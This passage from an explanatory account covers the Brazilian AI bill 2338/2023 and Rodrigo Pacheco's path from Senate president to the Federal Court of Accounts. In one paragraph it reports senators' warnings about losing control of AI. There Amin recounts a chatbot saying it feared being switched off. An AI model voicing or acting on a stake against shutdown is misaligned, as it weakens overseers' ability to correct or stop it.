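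Digital-rights groups got less of what they wanted. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of civil-society organisations that took part in the July hearings, supported regulation but wanted a complete ban on facial recognition in policing. The substitute bill restricted its use in public places but kept exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people and fugitives. Costa and unions also wanted to guarantee human review whenever software disciplined or dismissed a worker. Gomes rejected this and left the matter to future government policy.

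The substitute also replaced the single authority with a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that, under the passed text, the data-protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate the system, regulate high-risk uses and check that companies complied. Existing regulators would remain in charge of their own sectors.

### The vote of 10 December 2024

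Pacheco had wanted the full Senate to vote on 5 December, within hours of the committee's vote. Several senators protested that they had not read the text, and Plínio Valério pointed out that only 51 of the 81 senators had registered as present. As a compromise, Pacheco proposed that the Senate approve fast-track treatment that day and vote on the bill the following Tuesday. Girão objected that the rules required a longer interval, but Pacheco held to the agreement (Senado Federal, *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária*, 2024).

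Gomes defended the text by saying both sides were "sufficiently irritated", which he took as a good sign. He also spoke of more than 80 public hearings, while the official record lists 14 for the CTIA, the same number Pacheco gave.

On 10 December, before the vote, a group of artists including Marina Sena and the producer Paula Lavigne met Pacheco to support the bill, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*. In the chamber, Girão asked for one more debate and named 11 business groups he wanted senators to hear. Pacheco refused, citing the jurists' 12 hearings, the CTIA's 14 and a debate in the full Senate on 11 June, and called the discussion "absolutely mature", according to the Senado Federal transcript.

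Pacheco was largely right about the business groups, because representatives or consultants of eight of the 11 had already spoken at the hearings or the June debate. The exceptions were the data-centre association and two farming bodies. Girão had a stronger case when he complained about the text itself, because most senators had not sat on the CTIA and had five days to read a version that Gomes was still changing during the session.

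One of those late changes came from Esperidião Amin, a senator from Santa Catarina. He compared the SIA to Orwell's Big Brother and argued that only the president of the Republic could propose a new federal body. Gomes therefore changed Article 44 to authorise the government to set up the system, rather than creating it directly. This removed a possible ground for challenging the law in court, but it also let the government delay the system or never create it. Amin also wanted a list of uses that would not count as high-risk, such as narrow procedural tasks. Gomes said he would accept Amin's suggestions, but the only change announced before the vote was the one to Article 44.

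To keep the agreement, the parties withdrew every request for a separate vote on an amendment, including one from the PL on copyright and one from the PT on protecting children. Weverton Rocha, who had taken over the chair from Pacheco during Girão's speech, then called a symbolic vote, in which senators who approve stay as they are and nobody counts individual votes. The Senate passed the substitute text and sent it to the Chamber.

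Senators Girão, Cleitinho Azevedo, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta registered their opposition, according to the official record. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* listed only the first three. Several senators who let the bill through said they expected the Chamber to change it, so support was less solid than the symbolic vote makes it look.

### Pacheco's own arguments

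Pacheco made his fullest case for regulation in the justification he signed when he filed the bill, and even there he followed the jurists' reasoning closely. He began with the people AI already affected every day, through the content and advertising they saw online and through decisions on credit and public benefits. He then argued that clear rules also help companies, because they know what the law requires of them, so a country can both protect rights and encourage innovation.

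Gomes's changes fit poorly with that claim. He justified the looser rules on risk assessment as a way to respect and encourage economic freedom, which implies that the stricter rules would have limited it. Pacheco accepted the lighter text and, during the December debates, did not publicly defend the provisions it dropped.

Pacheco's own statements were more specific about social networks than about AI. In April 2024 he called for rules to stop platforms from capturing people's minds and spreading disinformation, hatred, violence and attacks on institutions, Craide (2024) reported. He was arguing for a separate bill on digital platforms, which the Senate had passed in 2020 but the Chamber had not. His January promise about the municipal elections reflected the same concern. But the agreement that allowed the AI bill to pass the Senate removed the clauses most closely related to that concern.

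In his formal request for the CTIA, Pacheco praised the jurists and asked the Senate to treat AI with the seriousness Brazilians wanted, but he did not name a particular danger. In an interview at the end of 2024, he listed the AI bill among his achievements, between a tax-procedure bill and the football law (O Mundo Diplomático, *Pacheco faz balanço positivo e aponta desafios para 2025*, 2024).

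Pacheco did not mention loss of human control in his request for the CTIA or in his remarks on the bill on 5 December, but his colleagues did raise it. Opening the June debate, Viana said that handing certain decisions entirely to AI could, in an extreme case, make stories of intelligent machines destroying human lives come true, according to Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024). On 5 December Hiran Gonçalves, a senator from Roraima, warned that people could lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. Amin told the story of a Google engineer whose chatbot had said it feared being switched off.

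The substitute text bans autonomous weapons and requires human oversight, but it defines systemic risk by the harm a general-purpose model could do to fundamental rights. It has no specific test for whether a model could escape its developer's control.

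## From the Senate to the Federal Court of Accounts, 2025 and 2026

Pacheco left the Senate presidency on 1 February 2025, with two years left in his term as a senator. Lula had told reporters that he wanted Pacheco to be the next governor of Minas Gerais. On his last day as Senate president, Pacheco said that he had always dreamed of governing his state, and that any politician who denied having that dream was not telling the truth. He would decide on his plans later, Congresso em Foco reported.

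Lula had good reason to ask Pacheco to run for governor of Minas Gerais. The state has the second-largest electorate in Brazil, and the winner of every presidential election from 1989 to 2022 carried it. A centrist candidate for governor could campaign for Lula among voters who distrusted the PT, and Pacheco could point to his law on state debt. He put off the decision for more than a year, and during that time a vacancy on the Supreme Court opened another possible position for him.

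### The Supreme Court seat

In October 2025 Luís Roberto Barroso, the justice who had ordered Pacheco to open the Covid-19 inquiry, took early retirement. The president of the Republic nominates each new justice, the Senate's CCJ questions the nominee, and the full Senate votes by secret ballot. A nominee needs 41 of the 81 votes.

Alcolumbre, who was by then president of the Senate again, wanted Pacheco for the Supreme Court seat. Lula instead nominated Jorge Messias, the attorney-general of the Union, whose office represents the federal government in court. The Senate rejected Messias, the first Supreme Court nominee it had turned down since 1894. The seat was still empty at the end of September 2026, according to Estado de Minas, a newspaper in Pacheco's home state.

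Alcolumbre's support could not guarantee Pacheco a seat on the Supreme Court, because the Senate can only approve or reject the president's nominee. Lula also had a practical reason to nominate someone else, since Pacheco could not run for governor of Minas Gerais as a Supreme Court justice.

### From the PSD to the PSB, and out of elections

In the first half of 2026 Pacheco moved from the PSD to the Brazilian Socialist Party (PSB), a centre-left party allied with Lula that includes the vice-president, Geraldo Alckmin. He probably moved because of the governor's race in Minas Gerais. In October 2025 the PSD had taken in Mateus Simões, then the state's vice-governor, who hoped to succeed Romeu Zema, a right-wing governor and critic of Lula. Pacheco could hardly run with Lula's backing in a party that was preparing to support Simões. Candidates must belong to their party for six months before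 an election, so anyone who wanted to run for a new party in October 2026 had to switch by early April.

Pacheco ruled out the race in May, and Patrus Ananias, a PT federal deputy, ran with Lula's support instead.

On 17 June Pacheco went further, telling reporters at a business conference in Brasília that he would not stand for any office again. According to Sobreira (2026), in *Rodrigo Pacheco diz que cogita afastamento temporário da vida pública*, he explained that he had promised himself on entering politics in 2014 that he would not stay forever, and that the date to leave had arrived. Asked whether he would take a sabbatical, he replied, "Could be." He said he had turned the page on a Supreme Court seat. He condemned what he called base and unfounded attacks on the court, but repeated that Congress should limit single-justice rulings and discuss fixed terms for justices.

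The promise he described is hard to reconcile with the previous sixteen months. If he had decided in 2014 to leave when his Senate term ended, he would not have needed to think about the governorship, let alone call it a dream. He may have changed his mind about the race and then remembered the promise. He renounced only elections, so he was still free to accept an appointment.

### What the TCU does

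The Federal Court of Accounts helps Congress supervise federal spending and, despite its name, is not part of the judiciary. Each year it examines the president's accounts and sends an opinion to Congress, which makes the final decision. The court itself judges the accounts of officials and others who manage federal money. It can fine them, order them to repay losses and suspend public tenders that appear irregular.

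The court's work often directly affects Congress. O Tempo's *TCU determina fiscalização de emendas Pix e impactos da Reforma Tributária* (2026) reported that the court ordered scrutiny of "Pix amendments" in August 2026. These budget amendments, named after Brazil's instant-payment system, let legislators send federal money straight to states and municipalities without tying it to a particular project. At the same session, the court approved audits of federal transfers made between 2020 and 2024 and blocked contracts at Banco do Nordeste, a federal development bank.

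The court's nine members have the title of minister. Congress chooses six and the president of the Republic chooses three. Two of the president's three must be career auditors or prosecutors from the court, one from each group. Members have life tenure but must retire at 75, as A Crítica noted. Pacheco was 49 when he joined and can stay until November 2051.

One objection is that Congress picks two-thirds of the body that checks money Congress has helped to direct. The 2020 to 2024 audits cover almost all of Pacheco's time as Senate president. A minister can withdraw from a case in which he has a personal interest, but politicians are still auditing a system they recently ran. The usual defence is that former legislators understand the budget better than outsiders do. That is true of Pacheco, who for four years chaired the joint sessions that voted on it.

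### The appointment

Bruno Dantas resigned from the TCU at the end of August 2026 to work in the private sector. Alcolumbre proposed Pacheco for the vacant seat, and 20 other senators from both the government and the opposition signed the proposal. The Senate approved Pacheco on 1 September by 63 votes to 4.

Senado Notícias reported that Renan Calheiros, the rapporteur, listed the AI bill first among Pacheco's initiatives, ahead of the Civil Code, state debt, football companies and vaccine liability. Only the state-debt law was mainly about public finance. Still, there is little doubt that Pacheco is formally qualified, because the constitution accepts notable knowledge of law and ten years of professional practice. Pacheco told the senators he knew what a court of accounts meant in a country that demanded quality in public spending.

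The speed of the appointment is easier to criticise than the choice of Pacheco. Estado de Minas headlined one of its articles on the process "express approval". A life appointment decided in days left people outside Congress little time to examine it, although senators knew Pacheco well enough to judge him quickly. The size of the majority is better evidence of his standing among colleagues than of how he would audit them.

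The Chamber of Deputies approved the choice later in September, and the government published Pacheco's appointment in a special edition of the official gazette on 28 September. He took office on 30 September, four days before the general election, with Alckmin among the invited guests. The TCU's president, Vital do Rêgo, is also a former senator, and his brother Veneziano was the Senate's vice-president under Pacheco.

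Jornal de Brasília's *Mudança no TCU deve gerar disputa por protagonismo após polêmica com Master* (2026) predicted that Dantas's departure would change the balance of power among the ministers and how the court worked. It linked the resulting contest for influence to the controversy over Banco Master, a private bank the central bank closed in 2025.

Pacheco may not have regarded the TCU as his last post. On the day he took office, Ramos (2026) wrote in *Discreto, Pacheco toma posse como ministro no TCU nesta quarta-feira* that Pacheco still hoped for a seat on the Supreme Court. This contradicts what Pacheco had said publicly in June, but the seat was vacant and a TCU minister can accept a nomination.

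Brazilian senators run with two alternates, so Pacheco's resignation did not require a new election. The first alternate, Renzo Braz, a businessman and former federal deputy from the right-wing Progressistas (PP), took the seat for the four months left in the term. According to Senado Notícias' *Suplente de Rodrigo Pacheco, Renzo Braz toma posse no Senado* (2026), he promised to defend the state's municipalities and businesses and to work against political polarisation.

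When Pacheco arrived at the TCU, a colleague was already leading an AI project there. Augusto Nardes, a minister since 2005, devised a forum for November 2026 that brought together the three branches of government to discuss AI in public services, according to Plateia's *TCU reúne três poderes em Brasília para definir as regras e limites* (2026). The programme included new auditing tools for the court. Jornal de Brasília's *TCU reúne Três Poderes para fechar regras de uso da IA* (2026) said that the organisers wanted a national commitment on ethical limits and data protection. This commitment would not have the force of law, but the TCU can audit the AI systems that federal agencies buy and use, so Pacheco could return to the subject there.

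### Bill 2338/2023 reaches the Chamber

Pacheco's AI bill had meanwhile spent eighteen months in the Chamber. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 but did not send it over until 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record. On 4 April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta of the Republicanos, ordered a special committee to examine it. A special committee replaces the several standing committees that would otherwise examine a bill in turn. This one had 34 full members, according to Congresso em Foco's *Hugo determina criação de comissão especial para regulamentação da IA* (2025).

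Motta chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a PP deputy from his own state of Paraíba, as rapporteur. Ribeiro was a reasonable choice because he had been rapporteur for the tax reform, another long and technical bill with many organised interests. Luísa Canziani, a PSD deputy from Paraná, chaired the committee.

The work plan of 27 May (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025) set aside June to September for hearings, followed by a report, debate and vote. The committee fell behind schedule, as the Senate's had. As late as 24 November it held a seminar in Fortaleza, which Carneiro and Fernandes summarised for its members in *Informação Técnica*. Ribeiro had said he would put the bill to a vote, but the committee finished the year without one. Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) warned that the lack of rules could set Congress against the courts during the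 2026 election. Pacheco had made the same argument for acting quickly before the 2024 municipal elections.

After Esperidião Amin's late change, the AI bill only authorised the regulatory system, the SIA, so Lula's government sent Congress a separate bill to set it up. According to *Indicacao no 121 2025 Mensagem 1.845 da Presidencia da Republica* (2026), a document from the Brazilian lawyers' institute, IAB Nacional, this second bill would create a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, a committee on regulation and innovation, and a committee of experts and scientists. It answered Amin's constitutional objection and also altered parts of the AI bill, so the deputies had two texts to reconcile.

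Business objections also continued. In May 2026 an opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that the bill promised companies predictability but could create uncertainty instead if the Chamber left it unchanged. The article also said the Senate had passed the bill unanimously, although four senators registered their opposition.

### The postponed vote

Deputies expected a vote in June 2026, but on 9 June Motta ruled one out for that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that Ribeiro had not finished his report and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Other bills, which the president had marked urgent, had also passed their deadlines and were blocking the agenda.

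Motta's third reason follows from Pacheco's decision to file the jurists' draft as a Senate bill, which let senators reject any changes the Chamber made. This protected the Senate's text but also gave the Chamber a reason to delay.

Ribeiro spoke at the same Brasília conference as Pacheco on 17 June. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that he asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill encouraging investment in data centres but refused to add those incentives to the AI bill. Keeping them separate avoided another dispute over the AI bill, this time about tax breaks.

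By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) said this left companies in a legal limbo, without a general AI law but still subject to the electoral court's strict campaign rules. At a Senate debate on 3 August, specialists and government representatives said the law should protect journalism and authors' rights without preventing innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

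On 1 October, the day after Pacheco joined the TCU, the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber attaches bills on similar subjects so that deputies can consider them together. Many legislators wanted a say in AI law, and their proposals gave Ribeiro more material to accept or reject.

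### After the elections

On 23 November, after the elections, the columnist Matheus Leitão described the bill as still stalled. In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, Leitão (2026) blamed a group of deputies aligned with the technology platforms, among them Nikolas Ferreira, a PL deputy from Minas Gerais. He wrote that the companies' strategy was to delay the vote as long as possible and, if that failed, to strip the text of substance and leave the difficult questions to later regulation.

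His evidence is stronger for Bill 4675/2025, on competition in digital markets, which would create a unit in the antitrust authority, Cade, to supervise the largest technology companies. The lobbying letters and cancelled votes he described concerned that bill. Lobbying probably slowed the AI bill too, as it had in the Senate, but Ribeiro's unfinished report and the need for a deal with senators are enough to explain much of the delay.

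The Chamber passed the digital markets bill in early December, about ten days after Leitão's column. According to Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, the bill aims to stop large platforms from favouring their own products and now goes to the Senate. Motta stressed that the text forbids any interference in content moderation or freedom of expression, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. The vote is a sign that the platforms' allies can delay a bill but lack the numbers to defeat it. The vote did not advance Bill 2338/2023, a separate proposal.

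The current Chamber's term ends on 31 January 2027. The AI bill will not lapse, because bills from the Senate survive the change of legislature, but its special committee will dissolve. If the deputies have not voted by then, the next Chamber will need a new committee or a decision to take the bill straight to the floor. Any amendments the Chamber makes will go back to the Senate, where Pacheco no longer has a vote.
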